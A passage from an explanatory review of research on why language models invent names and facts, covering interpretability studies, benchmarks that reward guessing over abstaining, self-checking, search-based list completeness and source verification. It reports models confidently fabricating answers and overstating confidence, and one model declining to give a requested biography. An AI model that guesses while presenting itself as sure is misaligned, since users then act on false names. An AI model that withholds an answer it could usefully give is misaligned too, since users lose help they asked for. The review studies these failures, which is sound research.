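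Brzezinka also tested eleven other models. In all four model families, hidden states distinguished real Polish names from invented ones before the answer began, but only Gemma-4-12B tended to decline to answer. Qwen3-14B confidently made up answers, and was right only 16% of the time even about the 10% of entities with the most Wikipedia views. A model can therefore carry a signal that a name is unfamiliar and still answer, presumably because its training never linked that signal to declining.

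### The kind of fact matters too

Whether a model invents an answer also depends on what the question asks about the name. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four small open-weight models about made-up subjects they could not know, with 200 questions for each of 15 kinds of fact. For each kind, they measured how well one simple formula, fitted on real examples, could turn the hidden state of a subject into that of the right answer. The formula works well for the country a landmark is in and less well for a company's chief executive.

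The better the formula worked, the more often the models answered instead of declining, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. Lu and colleagues suggest that a general formula gives the model a plausible answer even for a subject it has never seen. For example, one model placed the made-up landmark Tedoso Hall in the United States. The evidence is only a correlation across 15 kinds of fact, and some kinds may simply have more obvious default answers.

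When the formula worked poorly in a second test, on real subjects, false answers were less often real and suitable things. One model gave Yehudi Menuhin's father as Salomon Menuhin, a name that no publicly known person has. So questions whose answer is a person's name may produce fewer false answers than questions about countries, but a larger share of those false answers may be people who don't exist.

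### Several answers to one question

When asked for a list, a model must recall several answers without repeating itself. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, studied how Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B do this by asking them for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. They then estimated how much each layer raised or lowered the probability of each answer.

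One might expect the model to look up a different answer each time. Instead, it raised all three at every step and then lowered the ones already given:

- In the middle layers, attention copies information about the subject, such as the country, to the position where the next word will appear.
- From the middle to the late layers, other parts of the network raise the probability of all the answers, including those already on the list.
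- From about layer 28 of 32, attention picks out the earlier answers and lowers their probability, and the rest of the network strengthens this effect.

Earlier answers also helped the model produce new ones, which Yan and Jia had not expected. When they scrambled the model's representation of the earlier answers, the probability of the right next answer fell sharply.

The analysis covered only lists in which all three answers were correct, which were a small minority for songs and films (10 to 15% of requests). Any claim about false names, or about the seventh entry on a list of ten, is therefore an inference. Still, the mechanism suggests why later entries could be worse. Suppose a model has learned of four coral researchers, whose names have probabilities of 50%, 30%, 10% and 5% for the first entry. The other 5% is spread over thousands of names that only sound right. If the model lists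 the four in that order and suppression removes each name after it is used, that removal alone raises the chance that the next name has no basis from 5% to 10%, 25%, 50% and finally 100%.

Help from earlier answers may also partly explain why the first entries, even when they are from the wrong field, set a pattern for later ones.

The default to decline may also offer little protection when a user asks for a list of experts. In the experiments on Batkin and Batson, the unfamiliar name was in the question, so the features could react before the answer began. A request for ten coral researchers contains no names, and its subject is familiar. The first unfamiliar name appears only when the model writes it, after the list has begun. The probe that Zhong and colleagues applied to each finished author name suggests that a warning signal may exist at that point, but none of these studies shows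 a model acting on it mid-list.

### When a common association wins

Sometimes a model has learned the right answer but gives one more strongly associated with part of the question. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a model that was asked for a famous singer in North Korea and answered Kim Jong Un. Kim's association with North Korea was so strong that the word "singer" had almost no effect.

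To measure this, they trained models on strings of random tokens, so the models had no outside knowledge to draw on. Each string in a pair shared most of its tokens with the other, but a small distinguishing part determined what came next. One version appeared between 2 and 100 times as often as the other. The measure is:

Relative error = how often the model gives the common answer to the rare prompt / how often it gives the common answer to the common prompt

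The frequency of the common answer rose with the logarithm of the imbalance, so each doubling of the imbalance added about the same amount. It also rose as the distinguishing part became a smaller share of the prompt ("singer" is one word of seven in "A famous singer in North Korea is") and as models grew, up to 13 billion weights. These trends can't continue indefinitely, because the frequency can't exceed 100%. Random strings lack the many other clues in real text, so the result about size doesn't mean that larger chatbots make more errors overall.

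Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy, a program that hides words in the prompt to find which ones the model is neglecting, then favors answers that depend on those words. This improved accuracy by 13 to 28% on three tests. The same neglect could explain some misfits, such as the established physicists on early-career lists, but no one has tested the remedy on lists of experts.

The evidence from ordinary questions is weaker. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) reports that 40 to 70% of the false answers it examined named something more popular than the right answer. If popularity had no effect, one might expect roughly 50%.

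In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models on a task closer to finding an expert. For their Scientist QA test, they paired scientists with similar careers and wrote a description that could fit either, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. One example describes a physicist who made major contributions but did not formulate special relativity, and the choices are Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. A model that follows the strong link between relativity and Einstein will wrongly choose Einstein.

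The models answered 2,925 such questions without web search. Hu and colleagues separately asked about the deciding fact for each scientist, to check whether the model knew it.

| Model and amount of thinking | Errors overall | Errors when it knew both facts | Errors otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.9% | 19.0% | 39.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.2% | 2.6% | 28.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, none | 37.2% | 34.5% | 41.3% |
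| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 6.0% | 27.9% |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.8% | 7.9% | 34.5% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.3% | 6.3% | 37.2% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest error rate, about 3%, but Gemini had written the questions in an earlier step. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, six of the eight configurations made no errors.

Hu and colleagues emphasize that many errors occurred even though the model had learned both facts. Such cases made up 53% of GPT-5.2's errors at high effort, partly because it had learned both facts for 87% of the questions. Its error rate was about six times as high on the other questions, so missing knowledge still matters a great deal. DeepSeek without reasoning is the clearest case of failing to use knowledge, since having learned both facts barely helped it.

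Fame alone doesn't explain the errors, because every model had a lower error rate when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two. For GPT-5.2 at high effort, the rate was 8.2% in those cases and 13.5% otherwise. Hu and colleagues infer that the errors come from links between a particular person and a particular prize, post or field, rather than from a general preference for famous names. That is plausible, but they could not measure how often such links appear in the training data. Their mathematical model doesn't confirm it either, because it assumes that the rest of the prompt has no effect on the choice between the two candidates, so the more common association determines the answer. A simpler possibility is that models have more information about famous scientists, which may make it easier to rule one out when the description doesn't fit.

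## Guessing, abstaining and how tests reward them

A model that can't recall a name can leave it out or write "I don't know". Whether it does so depends largely on its later training, which developers judge partly by test scores. Kalai and colleagues argue that most of these tests favor guessing, and that this helps explain why finished chatbots still hallucinate.

### A guess that costs nothing

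Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for anything else, so a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. OpenAI points out that over thousands of questions, lucky guesses make a model that guesses look better than one that answers "I don't know".

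To see how common this scoring is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from prominent leaderboards in June 2025, including GPQA (difficult science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam. Only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. It uses language models to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale, and an unhelpful "I don't know" might still score lower (3 or 4) than a fair reply with some hallucinations (5 or 6).

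The survey covers headline scores, a small part of all testing. One of the leaderboards belongs to a collection of hundreds of tests, some of which accept "I don't know". Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with its accuracy. But a model that gave only wrong answers, with a stated confidence of 0%, would have a perfect calibration score.

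Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They asked the questions once as written and once with an added statement that only right answers earn credit, so the model should always make its best guess.

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
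| o4-mini | Always guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Always guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. When both models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini had the higher accuracy.

GPT-5-mini also seems to have mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. The instruction made it answer an additional 62% or so of the questions, which added 5.8 percentage points of right answers and 55.9 of wrong ones. If the instruction left its other answers mostly unchanged, these extra answers were right only about 9% of the time, compared with 43% for the answers it gave without the instruction. The exact figures depend on the settings, since OpenAI had earlier reported that the same model declined 52% of the questions and got 22% right.

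Some of the authorship tests described earlier also reward guessing. Under the main measure used by Zhong and colleagues, an empty answer has an error of 1, the same as an answer with five wrong names. Kalhor and Mashhadi's co-author score has no penalty for extra names.

### Stating the penalty

The classic remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers, as some exams do. Kalai and colleagues propose that the question itself should also state the penalty, which they call an open rubric. Suppose a right answer earns one point, declining earns none, and a wrong answer costs L points. The expected score from answering is then:

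Expected score = p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero only if p exceeds a threshold t:

t = L / (1 + L)

If a correct answer earns 1 point and declining earns none, a 1-point penalty for wrong answers means a model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of 3 points raises that threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. A test can create the same incentive by giving partial credit for declining and none for a wrong answer. If declining earns 75% of the credit, for example, the threshold is 75%. Kalai and colleagues used this version in their main experiment because it is easier to explain.

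In a hypothetical example, a user asks for ten coral researchers, and the model's confidence in its entries, in order, is 95%, 92%, 88%, 84%, 79%, 72%, 65%, 57%, 48% and 40%. If a test scores each entry as a separate question, the best place to end the list depends on the penalty for a wrong entry.

| Penalty L | Threshold | Names to list | Expected right | Expected wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10 | 7.2 | 2.8 |
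| 1 | 50% | 8 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 75% | 5 | 4.4 | 0.6 |

At a penalty of 3 per wrong name, the five-name list has an expected score of about 2.5, while the full list of ten would score 7.2 − 3 × 2.8 = −1.2. With no penalty, adding an eleventh name would raise the expected score even if that name had only a 10% chance of being right.

Someone who needs every name on the list to be right has to be stricter. If the errors are independent, all five names have only a 51% chance of being right, and the list has to stop at the first three to keep that chance above 75%. The example also assumes that the model's confidence is accurate. If entries it rates at 79% are right only 60% of the time, adding the fifth name loses 0.6 points on average at a penalty of 3.

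### Answering twice

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether the scoring rule changes which version of a model looks better. In February 2026, they ran SimpleQA on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the program kept the first answer. Otherwise, it recorded an abstention.

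The table shows the results per 100 questions when the prompt didn't mention scoring. The wrong-answer counts are calculated from the published scores, so they could be off by about one because of rounding.

| Model | Right, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
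| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the models and one third for Claude. It also lost between 3 and 13 right answers per 100 questions, so all four models score lower with it on accuracy alone. If each wrong answer loses a point, all four score higher with it. GPT-5, for example, rises from 5 to 28 points per 100 questions.

That reversal happened when the models had not been told about the penalty, so it comes from the penalty and not from the open rubric. Stating the rule also lets the model adjust to it. When the prompt stated a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score without the check rose from 5 to 18, and Grok 4's rose from 2 to 22.

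Kalai and colleagues also report that under open rubrics the check helps at every penalty, including zero. But at zero the prompt told the models never to abstain, so the researchers had each model pick the better of its two answers instead. This raised accuracy by one or two points. The gain shows that a second answer can help even when wrong answers carry no penalty, but it isn't evidence about abstention.

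The models declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so declining every question would have scored higher. A negative score at a penalty of 9 means that fewer than 90% of the answers given were right, even though the prompt had told the model to answer only if it was more than 90% sure. A user who asks for only experts the model is 90% sure of will probably get a shorter list, but fewer than 90% of the names on it may be right.

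### When wrong answers agree

Consistency is a sign of truth because a question like those in SimpleQA has one right answer and many wrong ones, so two independent guesses seldom match. The strength of that sign depends on how often wrong answers agree. Suppose a model knows half the answers, which it gives every time, and guesses the rest. If its guesses match 2% of the time, about 98% of its matching pairs of answers are right, but if they match 32% of the time, only 76% are.

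GPT-5's results were close to the second case. Of every 44 wrong answers, 14 (32%) passed the check, and 42 of the 56 answers that remained were right. For Claude Opus 4.5, two thirds of the wrong answers passed. It had declined about a third of the questions before the check, so its remaining errors may have been mostly ones it tended to repeat. If so, asking twice helps least with models that already decline when unsure, though one model is weak evidence for that.

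Asking a third or fourth time would catch some more of these errors, but not those where the model nearly always gives the same wrong answer, as it can with invented names.

A broad request for experts has many good answers, so a rule that discards names that don't appear every time would also discard real experts. It would make more sense to ask a separate question about each name repeatedly, such as where the person works, and compare the answers.

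### How often current models guess

The most widely reported figures on guessing come from Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the firm's benchmark, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software. The version in use since October 2026 has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy. Models answer without web search.

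Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as:

Hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)

The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer to the questions it fails to get right. It is not a share of all answers, because this formula leaves out right answers.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate in mid-November at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

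Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 11% of the remaining questions, or between four and five of every hundred questions overall. For other models, the share of wrong answers can be calculated from the net score, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. By early December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 79% right and a net score of 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly.

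| Model | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Wrong as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 4% |

Fable has a higher hallucination rate than Opus but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly and so has fewer left to get wrong. For the same reason, the rise in hallucination rate from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra does not necessarily mean more false answers. GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy was second only to Fable's, which implies between 12 and 20 wrong answers per hundred questions.

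The last column is the most useful for someone who has just received an answer. About one in eight of Fable's answers was wrong, compared with one in 24 of Argon's, but Argon answered only about half the questions. Neither figure applies directly to lists of experts, whose subjects may be much more obscure than those in the test.

A low rate doesn't require much knowledge. According to Artificial Analysis, the very small MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on an earlier version of the benchmark in June 2026, at 1%. OpenAI argues that it may be easier for a small model to recognize its limits, since a model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that has learned some must estimate whether its answer is likely to be right. But a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, so the rate means little without the model's accuracy.

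The best results have improved quickly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of the first 40 models tested had a net score above zero, with a top score of 13. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed a top accuracy of 57%. Fable's 79% was on a harder set of questions.

### Do test scores shape the models?

The incentive argument is weakest in linking test scores to training. The survey shows what tests reward, and the two-answer experiment shows which version of a model would score higher, but neither shows that developers trained their models to guess in order to raise their scores.

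OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, which is more careful than o4-mini, even though it scored slightly lower on SimpleQA accuracy. Companies compete on much the same public tests, yet their models' hallucination rates range from 4% to 59%. A shared incentive can't explain that difference, so the companies' own training choices must matter a great deal. The incentive could still explain why no company has had much to gain from a model that declines to answer more often.

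That may be changing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists AA-Omniscience among its tests of factuality, and the benchmark now counts toward a prominent overall ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. Even under the index's previous version, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed that model's gains partly to fewer hallucinations. Including hallucination rates in the index is close to what Kalai and colleagues want, since they argue that changing the main scores will do more than adding separate hallucination tests. Another 10% of the index still comes from HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam that counts only right answers.

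However, the new formula can lower a very accurate model's score for giving a right answer instead of declining. With 79 right answers, 12 wrong and 9 others, Fable earns 7.9 index points for accuracy and 2.14 for its hallucination rate, or 10.04 in all. Suppose it declined one of those nine questions but could have answered it correctly. Answering would raise its accuracy points to 8.0, but its 12 wrong answers would then be out of 20 questions not answered correctly, instead of 21. Its hallucination rate would rise to 60% and earn only 2.0 points, reducing the total to 10.0. A fixed penalty for each wrong answer would avoid this problem.

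### A test on one person

General benchmarks don't show how often models guess about people in particular. *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) is a small test of this. Between April 2025 and February 2026, Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, asked models for a "biography of Martin Monperrus" and counted the false statements.

Of the 33 models ranked, 13, including GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, made no false statements. o4-mini made seven, Grok 4 made nine and GPT-OSS-20B made at least ten. GPT-5-mini also made fewer errors than o4-mini on SimpleQA.

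Several of the errors were misattributions. Two models credited Monperrus with GenProg, a program by other researchers, and one credited him with RepairThemAll, which is by former students alone. Other models added European Research Council awards and named the wrong universities.

The test covers one person, with a single answer from each model, so a count of zero false statements could easily be luck. Counting false statements also favors short answers, since a model that wrote only "Martin Monperrus is a researcher" would have a perfect score. GPT-5-nano, which made no errors, wrote the shortest biography. The longest, from GPT-OSS-20B, was eight times as long.

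Recent system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, don't appear to give separate figures for questions about people, so it is unclear whether the newest models guess more or less often about people than about other subjects.

### When declining is the worse answer

Another model in the Monperrus test, Qwen3-235B, produced a statement that there was no widely recognized figure of that name, but no biography. Monperrus accepts that the statement was correct but calls the missing biography a different kind of failure. Someone trying to find out who works on automatic program repair would have learned nothing from the answer.

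How much harm a refusal does depends on what the user will do next. A reporter who plans to call every person on a list may want a name that has a 40% chance of being right, because a wrong one wastes only a few minutes. A program that writes references straight into a published article should leave that name out. Kalai and colleagues accept that the harm from an error depends on the situation, so they prefer to state the penalty in each question.

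They also concede that real users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers. A model could learn to follow stated penalties perfectly and still guess when a request doesn't mention any, and they didn't test whether training on open rubrics would change answers to ordinary requests. GPT-5-mini is an encouraging example. When the prompt didn't mention scoring, it declined most of the questions it was likely to get wrong, and it guessed when told to. This shows that one model can do both, but not that open rubrics would teach others to.

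For a list of experts, a better answer might include the uncertain names and mark them as guesses. In the invented coral example, the user would get five names the model is fairly sure of and five others to check first. Scoring that recognizes only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions can't give credit for this, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Each name would also need its own label, so that the labels aren't lost in copying.

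## What self-checking and web search change

A model that is unsure of a name can check its own draft, or search the web and cite what it finds, instead of guessing or leaving the name out.

### Questioning the draft

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had a model check its own lists without any outside help. Their method has four steps:

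1. The model drafts a list.
2. It writes questions that would test the entries in the draft.
3. It answers those questions without seeing the draft.
4. It revises the list in light of its answers.

In their example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg among politicians born in New York. When asked separately where each was born, it correctly answered Chicago and Boston, so the revised list could leave out both politicians.

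The method works because a model often answers a narrow question better than a broad one. The main test used Llama 65B, an open-weight model now far behind current ones, and 56 broad questions such as "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?" Only about 17% of the entries on the model's draft lists were right, but it answered about 70% of the separate, narrower questions correctly.

| Version | Share of entries right | Right entries per list | Wrong entries per list |
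|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 17% | 0.59 | 2.95 |
| Checked, with the draft in view | 29% | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| Checked without the draft, all questions together | 36% | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Checked without the draft, each question alone | 32% | 0.38 | 0.79 |

Hiding the draft from the model helped, presumably because a model that can see its earlier answer tends to repeat it. The most precise version removed 77% of the wrong entries but also more than a third of the right ones, though Dhuliawala and colleagues call that loss relatively small. Almost two thirds of the remaining entries were wrong.

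The method lost fewer right entries on a harder set of 55 lists, with topics such as the endemic orchids of Vietnam. When the model answered each question separately, right entries fell only from 0.55 to 0.52 per list, while wrong ones fell from 4.05 to 1.52. (By those counts, about 25% of the remaining entries were right, although the paper reports 22%.) In biographies, a version with an extra comparison step cut wrong facts from about 7.3 to 3.5 per biography, while right ones fell only from 9.3 to 8.8.

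Yes-or-no questions worked less well than open ones, and in some examples ChatGPT agreed with a statement whether or not it was true. For someone checking an expert by hand, "Where does she work?" is therefore a better question than "Does she work at Cornell?"

It is less clear how well the method would catch an invented person. The questions about birthplaces mostly caught misfits, real politicians who were born in a different city. If a model has made up Catherine Furst of Cornell, it may well answer "Cornell" again when asked where she works, and the paper doesn't measure how often this happens. The two-answer check described earlier, which researchers ran on models from 2025, removed many wrong answers but also some right ones.

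Self-checking also can't supply a fact the model never learned. Even in 2023, the search-based chatbot Perplexity did better than Chain-of-Verification on very rare facts.

### How complete a searched list is

As described earlier, search greatly increased the share of real local doctors in one model's recommendations. But a list of only real, suitable people can still leave out half of those who belong on it. Several recent benchmarks test for such omissions by asking systems with web search to find every member of a set.

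They usually report two kinds of score. The more forgiving one is F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The stricter measure is the share of lists with nothing missing and nothing extra. Suppose exactly 20 people have held a post. A list of only 19 of them has an F1 of 0.97, and a list of all 20 plus one person who never held it has an F1 of 0.98, but both fail the stricter measure.

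Whether that is too harsh depends on what the list is for. A reporter who needs three people to call loses little if the 20th is missing. But if the list omits the only woman who held the post, anyone who concludes from it that no woman ever did will be wrong.

Strict scores also fall quickly as answers get longer. In *WideSearch*, Wong, Wang and colleagues (2025) had systems fill in large tables, such as every Taylor Swift concert from 2010 to May 2025 with its date, country, city and venue. The average English answer contains about 940 separate facts. If a system got each fact right 99.9% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would produce a fully correct table of that size 39% of the time. At 99%, it would succeed less than once in 10,000 attempts.

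The best system in that test, which ran several o3 agents from OpenAI in parallel, got 5.1% of tables entirely right. People working alone, with any tools and as much time as they wanted, got 20% right, though on only 20 of the tasks. The systems missed correct items more often than they added false ones, partly because they failed to break a broad request into all the searches it needed, or stopped searching when a search found nothing.

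Newer systems do much better on partial scores. The highest average F1 in the 2025 test was 62 for single facts and 39 for whole rows. *SearchOS-V1* (2026), a system in which several agents share a record of what they have found, reached 80 and 57. People working alone had scored 82 and 69, so the remaining gap is mostly in getting whole rows right.

A Korean version of the test, *Ko-WideSearch* (2026), separates finding the members of a set from filling in their details. GPT-5.5 had an F1 of 93 for finding the members and 54 for complete rows, and it got only 19% of tables entirely right. A system might find all 34 rows of an election table but give the wrong age for one winner. If lists of experts work the same way, a current system with search will name most of the right people but often get a post or a date wrong. The comparison may not hold, though, because election results come from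 official tables and there is no official table of, for example, coral researchers.

### More searches, more complete lists

*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) contains 900 questions that take several steps to answer, most with lists as answers. The best system, Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent, had an average F1 of 82 but gave a fully correct answer only 66% of the time. It found all the correct answers but added extra ones in 10% of cases, found only some of the correct answers in 14%, and found none in the other 10%.

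One question asked which botanists with papers in a certain Oxford collection had never been Sherardian Professor of Botany. GPT-5 Pro found the right list of botanists, all of them real people, but didn't remove those who had held the chair.

The newest scores on these questions come from the *DeepSearchQA* leaderboard (2026) by OpenRouter, which sells access to many developers' models. The leaderboard varies how many search rounds a model may run before answering. The table shows the share of answers that were complete and contained nothing extra.

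| Model and search engine | Up to 1 round | Up to 5 rounds | Up to 25 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Parallel | 34.8% | 58.0% | 77.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Parallel | 42.7% | 59.4% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Perplexity | 38.0% | 60.0% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, Parallel | 22.0% | 51.5% | 64.0% |

For Claude Opus 5, the extra rounds more than doubled the share of complete lists and raised the cost per question from $0.12 to $3.32. GPT-5.6 Luna scored nearly as high for $0.10 per question, but its score is based on only 100 questions, so the true figure could be from about 64% to 81%. The models received only excerpts from search results, and OpenRouter expects full agents, which can open whole pages, to score higher. But the questions are public, so newer models may have been trained on some of the answers.

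In one failed run, the model had to name the universities that appeared in all three rankings. It answered Harvard and Yale, with a stated confidence of 55%, and missed Columbia, Princeton and Stanford because it never searched separately for one of the rankings.

A system also has to decide when to stop searching, which Gupta and colleagues describe as telling "I have not found it yet" apart from "It does not exist". Their questions have fixed answers, unlike a request for "leading researchers", so high scores on these benchmarks are little help in judging who is missing from such a list.

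### What a source has to do

These benchmarks score only the final list, not how the system arrived at it, so a system can pass by luck or with sources that don't support its answer. A user without an answer key has to rely on the sources, which should exist, contain what the answer attributes to them, and be reliable.

In an invented example, a chatbot's list of experts includes "Dr. Baker, head of the coral disease laboratory at a university in Florida", with a link to a web page.

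| What the reader finds at the link | Exists | Says what is claimed | Reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because there has never been a page at that address | No | – | – |
| The university's current staff page, which names Baker as a member of the laboratory and Chen as its head | Yes | No | Yes |
| An automatically generated directory that names Baker as head, although Baker left two years ago | Yes | Yes | No |

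The staff page can most easily fool a reader, because the link works, the university is the right one and Baker's name is on the page. A reader has to check another source to find out that the directory is outdated.

A program can guarantee that a source exists. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, explains how some academic search tools do this. The database gives each passage an identifying code, and the model writes only that code after a claim. An ordinary program then confirms that the code belongs to a passage the search returned, and replaces it with the author, title and year from the database. The model therefore cannot make up a reference, but it can still attach a real one to a claim that the paper doesn't support. Tay considers none of the methods for detecting this foolproof.

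The same approach could work for experts drawn from a database of author records, although the description beside a name could still be wrong. Chatbots that search the open web cannot easily use it, because the web has no fixed set of records.

### Audits of search assistants

The largest figures on sourcing in everyday assistants concern news. In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, published a study with the BBC. According to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), 45% of the answers tested had significant issues and 31% had sourcing problems. Broadcasters stand to benefit from such findings, and the EBU has cited the study to call for rules that recognize public media as "anchors of trust". The figures also predate the current models and don't measure how often an assistant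 would give a bad source for an expert's post.

Few readers are likely to notice such problems. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to Reeves (2026) in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*. For everyone else, a link mainly signals that the answer has support, whether or not it does.

Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, reports that chatbots can get facts right but still lend legitimacy to conspiracy theories because they fail on context and judgment. A list of experts could do this by presenting a prominent conspiracy theorist, with an accurate job title and a working link, as one authority among several. Answers may also change from day to day, as the title of Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* suggests. If so, a chatbot that passes a check once may still give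 the next user a wrong answer.

### False references that seem to check out

Search can make a false reference look true. Tay investigated a paper that doesn't exist but had 43 citations in Google Scholar. The free version of ChatGPT, which then ran GPT-5.2 Instant, searched the web and wrongly confirmed that the paper was real. As proof it linked to a page from another journal, but that page only cited the same paper. The paid version only sometimes found a social media post that exposed the reference as false.

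How strongly a web page that mentions a reference suggests that the paper is real depends on how often false references are mentioned online too. Suppose that a reference has a 50% chance of being real, and that 99% of real papers are mentioned somewhere online. If only 2% of false references are mentioned, finding a mention raises the chance that the paper is real to 98%. If half of them are, it raises the chance only to 66%. Each article that copies a false reference makes this check less useful.

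People cited nonexistent papers before language models did. Some of the articles that cite Tay's example are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, though the articles are so poor that even these dates are doubtful. People have long copied references from other papers without reading the works cited, and a typing error can make a reference to a real paper point to one that doesn't exist.

Google Scholar makes the problem worse. When it finds a reference that matches no document in its index, it may create a record marked "[CITATION]" from the reference alone. The record then collects citations like any other. This is useful for real works that are not online, but false references can get records in the same way. Library software can then generate a catalog page for the nonexistent paper, with an option to request a copy.

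OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar seem to show only references they can match to a work in their own databases, which makes them safer for checking whether a paper exists. But if the matching is too loose, they may link a false reference to a real paper with a similar title. A record also shows only that something was uploaded or published. The fake papers on Zenodo have real DOIs, so they exist in this sense, and readers can rule them out only by checking the third property, reliability.

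Checking an expert against a page that the expert's employer controls is like checking a reference against the original document. Other pages can repeat an invented name, just as articles repeat a false reference.

### Do models prefer prestigious sources?

When a search finds more papers than an answer can use, the model has to choose among them. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether prestige affects that choice. The researchers wrote 250 research questions in computer science and asked eight models to recommend one of ten papers for each. The models were given each paper's abstract, venue (the journal or conference) and citation count, and its authors' affiliations and h-indexes. The researchers then swapped the prestige data between high- and low-ranking papers, left the titles and abstracts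 unchanged, and asked again.

The full experiment produced 17,898 usable answers. After the swap, the models changed their recommendation 39.2% of the time, ranging from 22% for GPT-5.4 to 63% for Llama 3.1 8B. Chance probably explains some of these changes, because the models ran at their default settings, which allow different answers to the same prompt. In a milder test, which only inflated the prestige of mid-ranking papers, 21.7% of recommendations changed. Chance can hardly explain more than that, so the swap itself probably caused at least 17 of the 39 percentage points.

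This shows that the models react to prestige, but the evidence that they favor it is mixed:

- With the true data, high-ranking papers received 52% of the recommendations, although they made up 30% of the candidates. After the swap, the same papers received 33%, which suggests that much of their advantage came from prestige.
- Yet only 41% of the changes after the swap went to a paper with more prestige.
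- When the researchers inflated a paper's prestige, 68% of the changes went toward higher prestige. But models chose the inflated papers only 27.1% of the time, compared with 25.6% expected by chance, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose them less often than chance would predict.

The paper also says that inflation altered only one of the ten candidates, which would make the chance rate 10%. A rate of 25.6% fits two or three inflated papers better, so the comparison with chance needs some caution.

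In a pilot with three small models, the authors' standing mattered at least as much as the venue. Two of the five signals, the team's median h-index and its highest h-index, describe that standing, and together they had a weight of 0.48. Venue had the largest weight of any single signal, 0.35, which is why Jinadu and colleagues call it the dominant signal. The authors' institutions hardly mattered, with a weight of 0.03.

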